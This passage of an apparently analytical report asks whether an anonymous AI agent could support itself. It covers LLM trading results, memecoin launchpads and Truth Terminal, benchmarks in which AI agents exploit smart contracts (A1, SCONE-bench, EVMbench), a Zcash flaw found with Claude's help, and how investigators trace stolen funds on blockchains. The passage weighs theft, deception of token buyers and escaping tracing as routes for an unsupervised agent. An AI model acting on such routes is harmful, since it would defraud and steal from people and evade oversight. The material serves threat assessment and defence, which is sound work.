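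Another live test, *When Agents Trade* (2025), covered cryptocurrency and stocks. It ran several agent designs on different language models and found that the design affected results more than the model did. Some designs took large risks and others were cautious. This makes it hard to credit a model with a good return, since a high-risk design will do well whenever prices rise.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tried to separate skill from luck by measuring alpha, the part of a return that remains after subtracting what the trader would have earned by holding the market and common types of stock. Wang ran six models 91 times on historical US stock data, showing them no headline before its publication time. No run had a statistically significant alpha. When Wang reran a model with only the random seed changed, the two returns differed by an average of 5.2 percentage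 points. The gap between the best and worst models in 2026 was 8.7 points, so more than half of it could easily be noise.

Wang also compared each decision with the same decision about a random stock from the same sector. On average, the models' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile, where chance would give the 50th. A simple trend-following rule made more money than any of the agents. The models followed instructions much better than they picked stocks. When he told one model to keep 30% of its money in cash in uncertain or falling markets, it reduced its stock holdings in every pair of runs.

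His models were small or mid-sized, but stronger ones have also struggled. In *Quant-Arena*, Qian, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had nine frontier models write trading strategies for Chinese stocks. The models could test their code on data from 2022 and 2023 before the researchers ran it on data from 2024. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but no model beat a portfolio that held every stock in equal amounts. This test is particularly useful because an agent that writes a good fixed-rule bot doesn't have to trade quickly or consistently itself.

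Neither study used cryptocurrency, whose markets may contain more mistakes for an agent to exploit. But people who build crypto trading agents are also doubtful. The team behind ElizaOS, the agent framework that Spore.fun used, told Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) in an interview for *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. Yu and colleagues examined ten prominent investment agents and found that only three actively traded with pooled funds. Even when an agent's address was public, they couldn't tell whether the agent or a person had started each trade.

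### Truth Terminal and GOAT

Truth Terminal, the usual example of an AI that made a fortune, did so by promoting a token. Andy Ayrey, a researcher from New Zealand, built it from a language model and gave it an account on X, where it posted about a joke religion based on an obscene internet meme. In late 2024 an anonymous person used Pump.fun, a website for creating tokens, to launch GOAT, a token named after the joke. People sent some of the tokens to a wallet associated with the agent, and Ayrey held the wallet's keys.

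Truth Terminal promoted GOAT to its followers, and the price rose sharply. Marino and Juels report that the tokens in Truth Terminal's wallet became worth more than $1 million. Most of this gain was unrealized, since collecting it would have required selling the tokens. The agent also received private funding from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

The gain didn't last. Yu and colleagues valued the agent's assets at $17,485 on 30 November 2025, and a snapshot from the end of February 2026 shows a loss on its investments. They also say the project didn't provide an address where outsiders could check its trades, so they may have missed some of its holdings.

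Of 287,946 GOAT buyers' wallets that Yu and colleagues studied, 36% made money and 54% lost it, and the median result was a loss of one cent. Together the wallets were $24.1 million ahead, the best total of the 11 projects in the study, but the top 1% of winners took 78% of the gains.

Truth Terminal shows that an AI can attract attention and that attention can make a token valuable. It doesn't show that an anonymous agent can support itself, because a stranger created the token, a named person ran the project and kept the keys, and a famous investor supplied money.

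### How a launchpad sells a token

A launchpad is a service that lets anyone create and sell a token without writing a smart contract. The most prominent is Pump.fun, which runs on the Solana blockchain. Most of its tokens are memecoins, which have no business behind them.

A new token has no buyers or sellers, so the launchpad sells it along a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price as people buy. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026) gives Pump.fun's formula as

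y = y′ − k / (x + x′),

where x is the total amount of SOL (Solana's own coin) that buyers have paid in, y is the number of tokens they have received, and k = x′ · y′. The constants x′ and y′ are "virtual reserves". They make the curve behave like an automated market maker that already holds some SOL, even though nobody has deposited any.

Suppose x′ is 30 SOL and y′ is 1 billion tokens. The first buyer pays 1 SOL and receives about 32.3 million tokens. Other people then pay in 29 SOL, which raises the price to about four times its starting level. The next buyer also pays 1 SOL but receives only 8.2 million tokens. If the first buyer sells at this point, the curve pays about 3.75 SOL before fees, for a profit of 2.75 SOL, all of which comes from people who bought later.

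When buyers have paid in enough, the token "graduates", meaning the launchpad moves it to an ordinary automated market maker, where people can keep trading it. Virtuals Protocol, a launchpad for tokens linked to AI agents, uses a similar system on Base. More than 17,000 agents had launched there by September 2025, according to Yu and colleagues.

The creator of a token can make money by buying early and selling later, or through creator fees. A creator fee is a small percentage of each trade that the launchpad pays to the creator. At 0.3%, for example, $100,000 of trading would earn the creator $300. This income doesn't depend on whether the price rises or falls, and the creator doesn't have to sell any tokens to get it. But it stops when people stop trading, which usually happens quickly.

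### How many tokens last and who profits

Most tokens never graduate. *The Memecoin Phenomenon* (2025) tracked tokens created on Pump.fun in the last three months of 2024 and found that the daily graduation rate peaked below 2%. *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens* (2026) found that the median token that did graduate took 4.4 minutes and about 457 trades. That is nearly two trades a second, so many of the buyers are probably bots.

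These rates are somewhat uncertain. Kamat (2026) notes in *Auditing Collector-Generated Graduation Labels on Pump.fun* that the platform doesn't report when each token completes its curve, so analysts have to infer it from other data. Graduation also overstates success, because it shows only that people bought the token for a few minutes, and the price can collapse the same day.

Most of the gains from trading AI-agent tokens have gone to a small share of wallets. Yu and colleagues studied 925,323 wallets that held tokens from 11 AI-agent projects on Solana, including Truth Terminal. By the end of February 2026, the wallets had lost a combined $191.7 million. About 28% of them had made money, and the top 1% of these winners, 2,590 wallets, took 81.4% of all gains, or $1.81 billion. Agent tokens had fallen by an average of 93% from their highest prices, while SOL fell 54% from peak to trough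 during the study.

The study has two relevant limitations. One person can own many wallets, so the wallet counts don't measure how many people won or lost. The researchers also inferred purchases from changes in each wallet's balance, so they counted free tokens as purchases at the market price. Creators often keep or receive free tokens, so the study probably understates how much they made. Two of its three authors work for Pantera Capital, a cryptocurrency investment firm, which makes the unflattering results more credible.

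Token prices also had little to do with how well the agents invested. Axelrod, a trading agent on Virtuals, never managed more than $2,244, but its token was worth $22.7 million at its peak. No plausible trading profit on $2,244 would justify that price, so buyers were evidently betting on the token's popularity.

AI-branded tokens as a whole did better than these agent tokens, but still lost value. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, since updated with newer data) followed 275 tokens from 6 April 2025 to 1 September 2026, when 195 were still trading. The group's total value fell by 36%, from $18.05 billion to $11.48 billion, and almost all of the loss came from falling prices among the surviving tokens.

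Many new tokens appeared during those 17 months. Shen and colleagues counted 979 in September 2026, with a median value of $234,397, compared with $5.2 million for the earlier group. Part of the difference comes from a broader search. About 39% of the tokens were worth less than $100,000, while the ten largest held 58% of the total value. The largest tokens mostly belong to infrastructure projects such as blockchains and computing networks, so their success is weak evidence of what an individual agent could raise. The count excludes 216 tokens listed only as AI memecoins.

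Running a launchpad has been a much better business than launching a token on one. *Toward Web 4.0* also shows this in a smaller comparison of 13 agent projects with tokens, in which the launchpad Virtuals had about 90% of the total value.

### What an anonymous newcomer could expect

A newcomer that searches for MEV would probably lose money at first, because it would pay for failed attempts and bid against firms with faster systems and close ties to builders. The 19 searchers that Wu and colleagues studied kept about 0.04% of the value they traded. At that margin, an agent that costs a dollar an hour to run would have to win about $64,000 worth of trades a day to break even. That is possible, and smaller searchers earned wider margins on less popular tokens, but they too relied on centralized exchanges. An agent that can't open an exchange account has to look for trades that the established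 bots have missed.

The stock studies suggest that if the newcomer lets a language model pick its trades, it should expect roughly the market's return, minus the cost of running the model. At a 10% annual return, it would need about $88,000 to cover expenses of a dollar an hour. Trading could therefore help support an agent that already has money, but it's a poor way to start from nothing. Large bets could occasionally multiply a small sum, as DeepSeek's first nine days show, but they are more likely to wipe it out.

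Launching a token has the best chance of a large payoff but probably the worst typical result. At the late-2024 graduation rate, a creator who launches 100 tokens should expect fewer than two to graduate. Creating a token is cheap, so an agent could keep trying, but thousands of other people and bots are doing the same. Anonymity is a disadvantage here too. The Virtuals team told Yu and colleagues that founders who identify themselves tend to do better because buyers see this as a sign of commitment. GOAT's anonymous creator got around this by using the fame of an agent whose maker was publicly known.

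An agent could improve its odds by deceiving buyers, for example by pretending to be a well-known person or making a token look more popular than it is. A newcomer with a valuable token would still have to sell it without driving down the price.

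## Taking money by exploiting smart contracts

An agent that can't support itself through trades or tokens could try to steal instead. A mistake in a smart contract's code can let a stranger withdraw other people's money without breaking into anything. *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) puts the money held in DeFi contracts at over $111 billion and past losses from such mistakes at more than $11.59 billion.

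### Why contracts suit automated attack

A smart contract's program and balance are on the public ledger, and many developers also publish the source code. An attacker can therefore study a contract without breaking into private machines, as a thief would have to do to study a bank's software. The attacker can also copy the blockchain's current state to a private computer and test attacks there for as long as they like. Ethereum's nodes must all get the same result from the same transactions, so an attack that works on an up-to-date copy should also work on the real network. A successful attack yields money immediately, whereas someone who steals a company's customer records still has to find a buyer.

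Trial runs are especially useful for language models, which often report flaws that don't exist. A trial shows whether an exploit increases the attacker's balance.

The attacker may not need much money. A flash loan is a loan that a contract makes and collects within a single transaction. If the borrower can't repay, the whole transaction has no effect, so the contract can safely lend millions to a stranger. An agent could use one if it had enough ether for gas.

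Many of the mistakes belong to a few well-known classes:

- Missing permission checks: anyone can call a function that the developers meant only for the contract's owner.
- Reentrancy: the contract pays out before it updates its records, so the recipient can make a second withdrawal against the old balance.
- Arithmetic errors: the contract rounds in the user's favour, and the user repeats the operation until the fractions add up. An attacker used a rounding error to steal over $120 million from the exchange Balancer in November 2025.
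- Price manipulation: the contract takes its prices from a small pool, where one large trade can move them.

### Past thefts replayed in simulation

According to Allen and colleagues, older programs that wrote attacks automatically relied on hand-made templates or formal analysis of the code. These programs had to show that someone could exploit a flaw, which *Beyond Detection* (2026) contrasts with the easier task of finding bugs that crash a program. Language models can try attacks that no template covers.

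Gervais and Zhou built a system called A1, which lets a model read a contract's code and balances, write an attack and run it on a copy of the blockchain. The model then receives feedback on whether the attack made a profit and, if not, why it failed, and it has up to five tries. In a replay of a theft from September 2023, the first try failed because the attacker had no permission to create tokens. On the second try, the model found a way to give itself permission but couldn't sell the tokens, because there was no pool to trade them in. On the third, it redeemed them for ether and gained 2.36 ETH, or about $3,900.

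Gervais and Zhou ran A1 with six models from mid-2025 on 36 past thefts. It reproduced 26 of them, worth $9.33 million, but one case from 2021 made up $8.59 million of that. The median was about $6,300, and five cases brought in almost nothing. Most of the thefts happened before the models' training data ended, so that data might have included accounts of them.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues ran a larger test for Anthropic and MATS, a research training program. Their benchmark, SCONE-bench, has 405 contracts that people exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent gets an hour, a copy of the blockchain and a million of the blockchain's native coins, and it succeeds if it gains at least 0.1 coins. Ten models, with eight attempts each, together exploited 207 of the contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated funds.

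Xiao and colleagues looked separately at contracts that thieves exploited after the models' training data ended, to reduce the chance that the models had memorized the answers. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these contracts, or 56%, for up to $4.6 million. Two contracts made up 92% of the money, and the other 17 averaged about $22,000 each.

They also report that models' takings on the 2025 thefts doubled every 1.3 months over a year, but this trend depends heavily on those two contracts. GPT-5 took $1.12 million from one of them. Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million of its $3.7 million total from the same contract by attacking every pool that traded the faulty token. The rise in the success rate, from 2% to 56% in a year, is better evidence that agents improved.

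### What it costs to search for unknown flaws

In these replays, the researchers already knew that each contract had a flaw. A thief would also have to pay to search the contracts that turn out to be sound. Xiao and colleagues measured this cost on 3 October 2025. They started with the 9.4 million contracts deployed on BNB Smart Chain in the previous six months and kept the 2,849 tokens that had public source code, recent trades and at least $1,000 available for trading.

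Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each found two previously unknown flaws, which yielded $3,694 when exploited in simulation. In one contract, a function meant to estimate rewards also credited them to whoever called it. In the other, anyone could claim a token's trading fees if its creator hadn't named a recipient.

| GPT-5's search | Amount |
|---|---|
| Model cost for 2,849 contracts | $3,476 |
| Cost per contract | $1.22 |
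| Cost per flaw found | $1,738 |
| Average revenue per flaw | $1,847 |
| Average profit per flaw | $109 |

A search is profitable if

p × R > c,

where p is the share of contracts in which the agent finds a usable flaw, R is the average revenue from one and c is the cost of checking a contract. Here p was 2 in 2,849, or about 0.07%, so R had to exceed $1,738.

The total profit of $218 depends on nobody else taking the money first. Before Xiao and colleagues could arrange a rescue, an anonymous "white-hat" hacker emptied the contract with the faulty rewards function, which held the larger sum, and returned the money to its owners. A thief took about $1,000 from the other contract four days after the agents found its flaw. If a rival had taken just the larger sum before GPT-5 could, GPT-5's search would have lost about $2,300.

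An agent also couldn't repeat the search every week, because the 2,849 contracts had accumulated over six months. With about 475 new contracts a month and the same hit rate, it would find a new flaw about once every three months. The money from these flaws wouldn't cover the dollar an hour that such an agent might cost to run.

Other features of the test make it too pessimistic. It covered one type of token on one blockchain, and a better filter would have skipped many unpromising contracts. Xiao and colleagues found that the number of tokens (units of text) Claude models needed for a successful attack fell by about two-thirds in six months. If the whole search had cost 70% less, the profit would have been about $2,650. The flaw in the rewards function would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June 2025, when the pools held more money, so an agent that checked new contracts continuously might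 have earned much more from it.

### Tests of newer models

OpenAI and Paradigm, a crypto investment firm, released another benchmark, EVMbench, in February 2026. It tests agents on 117 serious smart contract flaws from 40 security audits, mostly public competitions among auditors. (The first version had 120 flaws, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*.) Agents try to find the flaws, repair them and exploit a subset of them to steal money from the contracts. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on the thefts, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, released six months earlier.

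OpenZeppelin (2026), a firm that audits smart contracts, objected that the models had probably seen many of the audit reports during training. It also found at least four supposedly serious flaws that nobody could exploit, some because the contract's programming language already blocks the error. The firm has an interest in doubting automated auditors, but it explains each of the four flaws in enough detail for others to check.

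*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested five agents on 22 real thefts that happened after all the models had been released, so the models couldn't have seen them in training. For each theft, each agent had six hours and a copy of the blockchain from just before it happened. None of the 110 attempts made a profit, although the agent that was best at finding the flaws identified 65% of them. The agents spent most of their time reading code, gave up after failed transactions, or couldn't put together the necessary series of loans, approvals and trades.

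| Test | Newest models | Targets | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Mid-2025 | 27 past thefts from an existing benchmark | 63% |
| SCONE-bench, later thefts only | November 2025 | 20 thefts after 1 June 2025 | 65% |
| EVMbench | February 2026 | Flaws from audits | 71% |
| Peng and colleagues | February 2026 | 22 thefts after mid-February 2026 | 0% |

Memorization can't explain the whole gap between 65% and zero, because SCONE-bench's later thefts were also new to the models. Xiao and colleagues gave their agents eight attempts, plenty of starting money and a tool for finding the best trades, while Peng and colleagues required theirs to obtain the tokens for the attack themselves. Nearly every agent detected six simple flaws among the 22, so it is surprising that none could exploit even those. The setup may have held them back. Peng and colleagues also have ties to BlockSec, a security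 firm that benefits if clients still want human auditors. Their result of zero applies to models from February 2026, and more capable ones have come out since.

### The Zcash flaw

The best-documented flaw found by a newer model was in a cryptocurrency's own protocol, not in a smart contract. Zcash is a privacy coin, and Orchard is its newest pool for hidden payments. The network can't see the amounts, so each payment carries a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the payment follows the rules without revealing its details. In April 2026 Shielded Labs, a nonprofit that funds Zcash's development, hired the security engineer Taylor Hornby to look for flaws. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, and Hornby found a critical flaw with its help the next day.

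*The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) explains that one step in checking the proofs didn't ensure that a value equaled the number it was supposed to, so false payments could pass. Hornby and the model wrote a complete attack that produced unlimited counterfeit coins on a private test network. The flaw had existed since May 2022.

Hornby reported the vulnerability to Zcash's engineers that night. They didn't publish a fix straight away because the new code would have shown attackers where to look. According to *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated*, they first persuaded miners to block all Orchard payments, then completed the fix on 3 June. Zcash's coin, ZEC, fell 31% after the disclosure, according to The Block's *Security researcher finds Zcash vulnerability allowing 'unlimited' counterfeit minting; ZEC drops 31%*.

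The engineers reported no sign of counterfeiting and said the total supply was intact. Wilcox and colleagues also think counterfeiting unlikely, but they warn that cryptography alone can't rule it out. Zcash counts the coins that enter and leave each pool, so a counterfeiter couldn't have withdrawn more than Orchard officially held. But the pool might still contain counterfeit coins, in which case the last honest holders to withdraw would find nothing left. Shielded Labs has proposed a further upgrade that would let anyone check the ZEC supply, according to The Defiant's *Shielded Labs Proposes New Zcash Upgrade to Prove ZEC Supply*.

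Hornby had used AI tools on the project for weeks and found the flaw a day after getting a better model, which suggests that the model made a difference. But he already knew Zcash well, directed the model to one part of the code, and used software and prompts he had built for the search. An agent running the same model without that help might have found nothing. Wilcox and colleagues treat the fact that experts missed the flaw for four years as evidence that thieves missed it too. That argument will be weaker for the next flaw, because thieves can also use new models.

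### Whether AI carried out real thefts in 2026

Two thefts in April 2026 took almost $600 million in total. Many people believe groups linked to North Korea were responsible. Nick Carlsen, an investigator at TRM Labs, told Bloomberg that the thieves very likely had help from AI, because the attacks were much more sophisticated than earlier ones. Bloomberg's *AI-hacking threat pushes $130 billion crypto sector to the brink* adds that investigators generally infer the use of AI from an attack's methods and difficulty, and that such inferences are imprecise.

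Carlsen's informed opinion is only modest evidence that AI helped, because skilled people were stealing similar amounts before AI agents could help them much, and a group may improve for other reasons. His opinion isn't evidence that an agent chose the targets or kept the money.

The number of DeFi thefts almost doubled from March to April and reached a record. Most were small, and several researchers attribute them to widely available AI models. Cheap AI tools would produce this pattern, but so could a few active gangs or copycat thieves, so one month's increase is weak evidence that AI is responsible. Many of the people Bloomberg quotes work for firms that sell protection against such attacks.

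AI companies can judge this better because they can see how customers use their models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had manipulated Claude to try to break into about 30 organizations and had succeeded in a few cases. Comparable evidence about the April thefts would settle much of the question.

So far, the evidence better fits people using AI to steal than AI stealing on its own. Tests also suggest that a thief may stay involved because human help makes an agent more successful. Peng and colleagues report that an agent's score on thefts rose from 65.2% to 95.7% when EVMbench's makers gave it hints from people.

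### What defenders can do

Gervais and Zhou worry that AI favours attackers. They estimate that if one contract in a thousand has a suitable flaw, an attacker breaks even when a flaw is worth about $6,000, but a defender needs one worth $60,000. Their defenders include people who report flaws for a bug bounty, a reward from the contract's developers. If the bounty is a tenth of the money at risk, for example, ten times as much money must be at risk to cover the same search costs. The attacker's threshold is close to the median theft that A1 reproduced, so roughly half of those thefts would have been too small to cover the cost of the search.

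Developers are in a much better position than bounty hunters because they know which contract to check. At $1.22 a run, an agent could examine their code a hundred times for $122. They can also run these checks before anyone deposits money, when they can still change the code. OpenAI has committed $10 million in credits for its models to defensive work of this kind, especially on open-source software and critical infrastructure.

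An audit by an agent isn't enough, though. The best agent in Peng and colleagues' tests found 47.5% of the flaws in EVMbench, and all eight agents missed four of the 22 real ones. OpenAI notes that agents sometimes stop after finding one flaw, which is enough for a theft but not for an audit. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend having agents check for common mistakes and people look for project-specific ones. The Zcash developers also combined methods. After the repair, two consultants from zkSecurity (2026) reviewed Orchard for a week, and Shielded Labs began working on a mathematical proof that the code has no further flaws.

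Contracts already in use are harder to protect. A white-hat hacker can rescue the money by exploiting the flaw, but must do so before a thief does. Xiao and colleagues tried to contact the developers of two faulty contracts, but got no reply about one and found no way to reach anyone about the other. Some contracts have an emergency stop, but many small ones have nobody watching them.

Competition limits what any one thief can earn. Bots can copy an attack while it is on the public list of pending transactions, and other agents search the same contracts for flaws. In Gervais and Zhou's simulation, success rates were 86–89% when the searcher spotted a flaw immediately and 6–21% when it spotted the flaw a week late. A successful thief must also move the proceeds before somebody traces or freezes them.

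Easy targets should also become scarcer as thieves empty faulty contracts and developers check new ones. The most valuable contracts have usually had the most scrutiny, so an anonymous agent would mostly find small sums to take. But Balancer lost over $120 million to a rounding error, and each better model gives thieves a reason to search old code again. If a thief finds a flaw in a contract that nobody can change or stop, users can protect their money only by withdrawing it, and only if someone warns them in time.

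## How well investigators can trace funds on a blockchain

When a thief empties a smart contract, the blockchain publicly records where the money goes next, but not the thief's name. To identify the thief, investigators group addresses that seem to have one owner (address clustering) and label each group with the name of a business or a known crime. They then ask a firm with identity records, usually an exchange, which customer sent or received the money.

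In *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013), Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues grouped and labelled addresses across much of the Bitcoin ledger and argued that an agency with subpoena power could identify who was paying whom. Their two rules for grouping addresses are still a good introduction to what tracing can do and how it goes wrong.

### Which Bitcoin addresses belong together

Bitcoin separately records each sum that someone receives, whereas Ethereum keeps one balance per account. Anyone who spends a sum of bitcoin must spend all of it. A transaction lists the sums it uses up (its inputs) and the new sums it creates (its outputs).

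Suppose Alice has 0.6 bitcoin at address A and 0.5 at address B, and she owes a shop 1 bitcoin. Her wallet uses both sums as inputs. Ignoring the fee, it sends 1 bitcoin to the shop's address, S, and the remaining 0.1 to C, a new address it creates for her change.

Under the common-input rule, investigators assume that one person controls all the inputs to a transaction, so they put A and B in the same cluster. If Alice later receives more money at B and spends it together with money from address D, D joins the cluster. Meiklejohn and colleagues used this rule to sort about 12 million addresses into 5.6 million clusters, not counting addresses that had never spent anything.

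They called the rule "quite safe" because different owners would have to reveal their private keys to each other to break it. But people can break it without sharing keys by using a CoinJoin, in which they build one transaction together and each signs only for their own input. If A belonged to Alice and B to Bob, the rule would wrongly treat Alice and Bob as one person. Analysts therefore try to recognize CoinJoins and leave them out.

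The rule also identifies whoever controls an address, even if someone else owns the money. For example, an exchange that pools its customers' bitcoin looks like one very rich user.

To connect C with Alice, investigators have to guess which output is the change. Meiklejohn and colleagues picked an output as the change if its address had never appeared before and every other output's address had. They made no guess if two output addresses were new, or if the payer had sent change back to an input address. In the example, the rule correctly picks C if the shop has used S before.

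But suppose Alice's wallet sends the change to an old address and the shop creates a new one for her payment. Under the rule, the shop's address now counts as Alice's change address and joins her cluster. When the shop spends that money together with money from its other addresses, the common-input rule adds those addresses too, so they all appear to belong to Alice.

Meiklejohn and colleagues ran into this problem on a large scale. They counted a guess as wrong if the supposed change address received money again later, and by that measure 13% of guesses were wrong. The rate fell to 0.17% after they allowed for the way gambling sites return winnings and waited a week before labelling an address. Even so, the rule put the exchange Mt. Gox, the payment company BitPay and the drug market Silk Road, which had different owners, in one cluster of 1.6 million addresses. They had to exclude more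 kinds of transaction and remove some errors by hand.

### Tests against known answers

These errors are hard to measure because few people publish lists of their own addresses. In 2015 a researcher exploited a weakness in a type of Bitcoin wallet to obtain the addresses of 37,585 wallets and test four rules on them. Möser and Narayanan (2021), in *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, built a much larger test from the ledger itself. If Alice later spends her change at C together with money from A, the common-input rule shows that C was hers. They collected 35.26 million transactions whose change address had been revealed this way.

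Researchers tested 26 rules for identifying change addresses, which receive the leftover bitcoin that a transaction returns to the sender. Most rules made few mistakes but identified only 10% to 30% of the change addresses. A machine-learning model that combined the rules found 82%, while wrongly picking 0.06% of the payments to other people. A simple vote among the rules found about 39% at the same error rate.

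Even a low error rate can ruin the clusters. Möser and Narayanan applied their model to about 310 million further transactions, using a stricter setting that had an error rate of 0.044% in the tests. If that rate held, the model would have made more than 130,000 false links. When they used the model's links to merge clusters, 113 of 273 known services ended up in a single cluster.

They largely solved this by also using the model's predictions to keep two clusters separate when one had very likely paid the other. This left seven false merges between known services, compared with 60 under a looser setting that accepted a 1% error rate.

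These results probably overstate how well the method works. The test takes its correct answers from the common-input rule, and it includes only people who later spent their change together with other money. People who carefully kept their addresses apart are less likely to be included, so the results are weaker evidence about careful criminals than about ordinary users.

Missed links can also make investigators underestimate how much money moved. Adding the model's change addresses raised the measured flow from 15 darknet markets to exchanges by 13.8%, from about 824,000 to 937,000 bitcoin. Some investigators accept missed links to avoid accusing the wrong person. *Increasing the Efficiency of Cryptoasset Investigations by Connecting the Cases* (2023) describes a study of online fraud that used the common-input rule, filtered out CoinJoins and left out the other rules because they produced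 too many false links.

### From a cluster to a person

The easiest way to label a cluster is to do business with its owner. Meiklejohn and colleagues made 344 transactions with exchanges, gambling sites, shops and other services, and noted which addresses the services used. This identified 1,070 addresses, and they could extend the labels to the rest of each address's cluster, covering more than 1.8 million addresses. They also collected over 5,000 labels from websites and forums, but considered them less reliable. A wrong label misidentifies every address in a cluster, so it does more damage when the cluster is large.

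A label such as "Mt. Gox" identifies an exchange, but the suspect is usually one of its customers. The ledger shows the deposit, but only the exchange's own records can show which customer's account it credited and what that customer did with the money inside the exchange. If the exchange keeps no such records or won't share them, an investigator may trace the money there and still be unable to identify a suspect.

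Meiklejohn and colleagues concluded that Bitcoin was unattractive for laundering large sums because a few exchanges handled most conversions into ordinary money. Their conclusion depends on criminals having to use exchanges that cooperate with the police, and nothing in the ledger's design ensures that they must.

### Tracing on Ethereum

Neither of the Bitcoin rules works for ordinary payments on Ethereum. Each payment comes from one account, so there are no inputs to group, and the unspent money stays in that account. Investigators can easily follow a single account, which may keep the same address for years, but it is harder to tell which accounts have the same owner.

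Investigators can use deposits to exchanges to help identify accounts with the same owner. Many exchanges give each customer a separate deposit address. If three accounts send money to the same address, all three may belong to that customer. However, the customer might have given the address to other people who owed them money.

Investigators can also look at who supplied a new account's first ether, which it needs to pay for gas. They will draw the wrong connection if the supplier is a service that funds thousands of strangers. An agent that pays through x402 may never receive ether, because the facilitator covers the gas. But the ledger still records the transfer that supplied the agent's USDC.

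Mixed balances also make funds harder to trace. Suppose an account receives 5 stolen ETH, then 5 ETH from an honest sale, and pays out 4 ETH. All 4 ETH count as stolen if the oldest money leaves first, but only 2 do if each payment contains a proportional share of the balance. The ledger doesn't show which ETH were spent, because ether in an account has no separate identity. Investigators therefore have to choose an accounting rule, and their choice can change which recipient they trace the stolen funds to.

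### What decided the largest cases

In the best-known cases, the ledger usually showed where the money was, and something else gave the authorities a name or a private key.

A hacker stole about 119,754 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016. Most of it stayed in one wallet for years, but smaller amounts moved through a darknet market and on to exchange accounts. Account records helped investigators link some of that money to a New York couple, Ilya Lichtenstein and Heather Morgan. In early 2022, agents decrypted a file in Lichtenstein's cloud storage and found the wallet's private keys, which let them seize more than 94,000 bitcoin, then worth about $3.6 billion. Prosecutors initially charged the couple with laundering the money, not with stealing it. Lichtenstein admitted the hack when he pleaded guilty in 2023.

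Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, paid extortionists 75 bitcoin in May 2021 after an attack on its computers. The FBI traced most of the payment through several addresses and seized 63.7 bitcoin a month later, worth about $2.3 million by then. The FBI could find the last address from the ledger, but to seize the funds it also needed that address's private key, which the ledger doesn't contain. Its public affidavit didn't explain how it had obtained the key.

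In October 2025, the US Justice Department asked a court for a much larger sum, 127,271 bitcoin worth about $15 billion, which it linked to Chen Zhi, the head of a Cambodian business group. Prosecutors accused him of running scam compounds with forced labour, and said his associates had split money among many wallets and then recombined it. The government already had the coins when it announced the case, but again did not say how it got the keys.

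Zhimin Qian pleaded guilty in London in September 2025 over about 61,000 bitcoin from an investment fraud in China. Attempts to buy expensive property had drawn attention to her, and police found the bitcoin through devices they seized from her rented house. Tracing then helped connect the coins to the fraud.

These are successes that governments chose to announce, so they are little help in estimating how often tracing fails. Tracing can also be slow. More than five years passed between the Bitfinex theft and the seizure. But the record doesn't expire, so one careless payment can expose a criminal's transactions from years before.

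### The Bitcoin Fog trial

The most thorough public challenge to tracing came in *United States v. Sterlingov*. Prosecutors accused Roman Sterlingov of running Bitcoin Fog, a mixer. According to the consultancy Stout, Bitcoin Fog had handled more than 1.2 million bitcoin, worth about $400 million at the time of the transactions. Two government experts relied on Reactor, tracing software made by Chainalysis. The defence called it "junk science" and asked Judge Randolph Moss to exclude the evidence.

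Sterlingov's lawyers relied partly on Jonelle Still, an investigator at Chainalysis's competitor CipherTrace. Fortune (2024) reports that she called Chainalysis's attributions "unverifiable" and pointed out that no standards body oversees such companies. Working for a competitor may have biased her view of the attributions, but the lack of a standards body can be confirmed independently.

Moss's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024) agreed with the defence that independent experts had not reviewed all of Reactor's rules and that Chainalysis did not collect its error rates in one place. Moss still admitted the evidence. He found substantial support for the view that the software was highly reliable and, if anything, conservative, meaning that it was more likely to miss a true link than to make a false one. He also noted that anyone could check a particular cluster against the public ledger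 with "a pad of paper, a pencil, and hours of work".

That is a good answer for clusters based on the common-input rule, which anyone can apply, but it is less convincing for Reactor's other rules, which depend on identifiers that Chainalysis has associated with particular services. The judge also had to decide only whether the methods were more likely than not reliable enough to present to a jury, so his ruling is not a measure of how often Reactor is wrong.

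The jury convicted Sterlingov in March 2024, and Moss sentenced him to 12 years and six months in prison and ordered him to pay $395.5 million, according to Inc. Russia. In addition to blockchain evidence, prosecutors compared internet addresses to connect Sterlingov with Bitcoin Fog. The appeal judges questioned this "IP overlap" evidence, according to ZippFeed's *Bitcoin Fog Appeal Puts DOJ's Global Crypto Jurisdiction Theory on Trial*. The Bitcoin advocacy site TFTC argues in *Justice in the Shadows* that no clear path on the blockchain led from Sterlingov's known address to the one that paid for Bitcoin Fog's web domain. The appeals court nevertheless upheld the conviction on 25 September 2026 and found the forensic evidence sufficiently reliable, according to Keely's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* (2026).

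Outsiders still can't test the commercial products properly. Möser and Narayanan note that the companies may have better data than academics but don't share their methods or data openly. Even Sterlingov could not see everything used against him. In September 2023 the government's expert prepared extra material for the defence on the rules, but Moss let only Sterlingov's lawyers read it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attorney-Eyes-Only Disclosure of Heuristics Used by Government in Analyzing Blockchain Transactions*.

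A company may have good reason to keep some of its rules secret, since criminals could use them to avoid detection, but it could still publish its error rate. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) suggests a way to calculate that rate. When police seize a wallet, they learn which addresses belong together, and they could share that information to test the clusters. This would be a better test than the ledger-based one because it would include criminals who tried to hide.

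### When the owner is an AI agent

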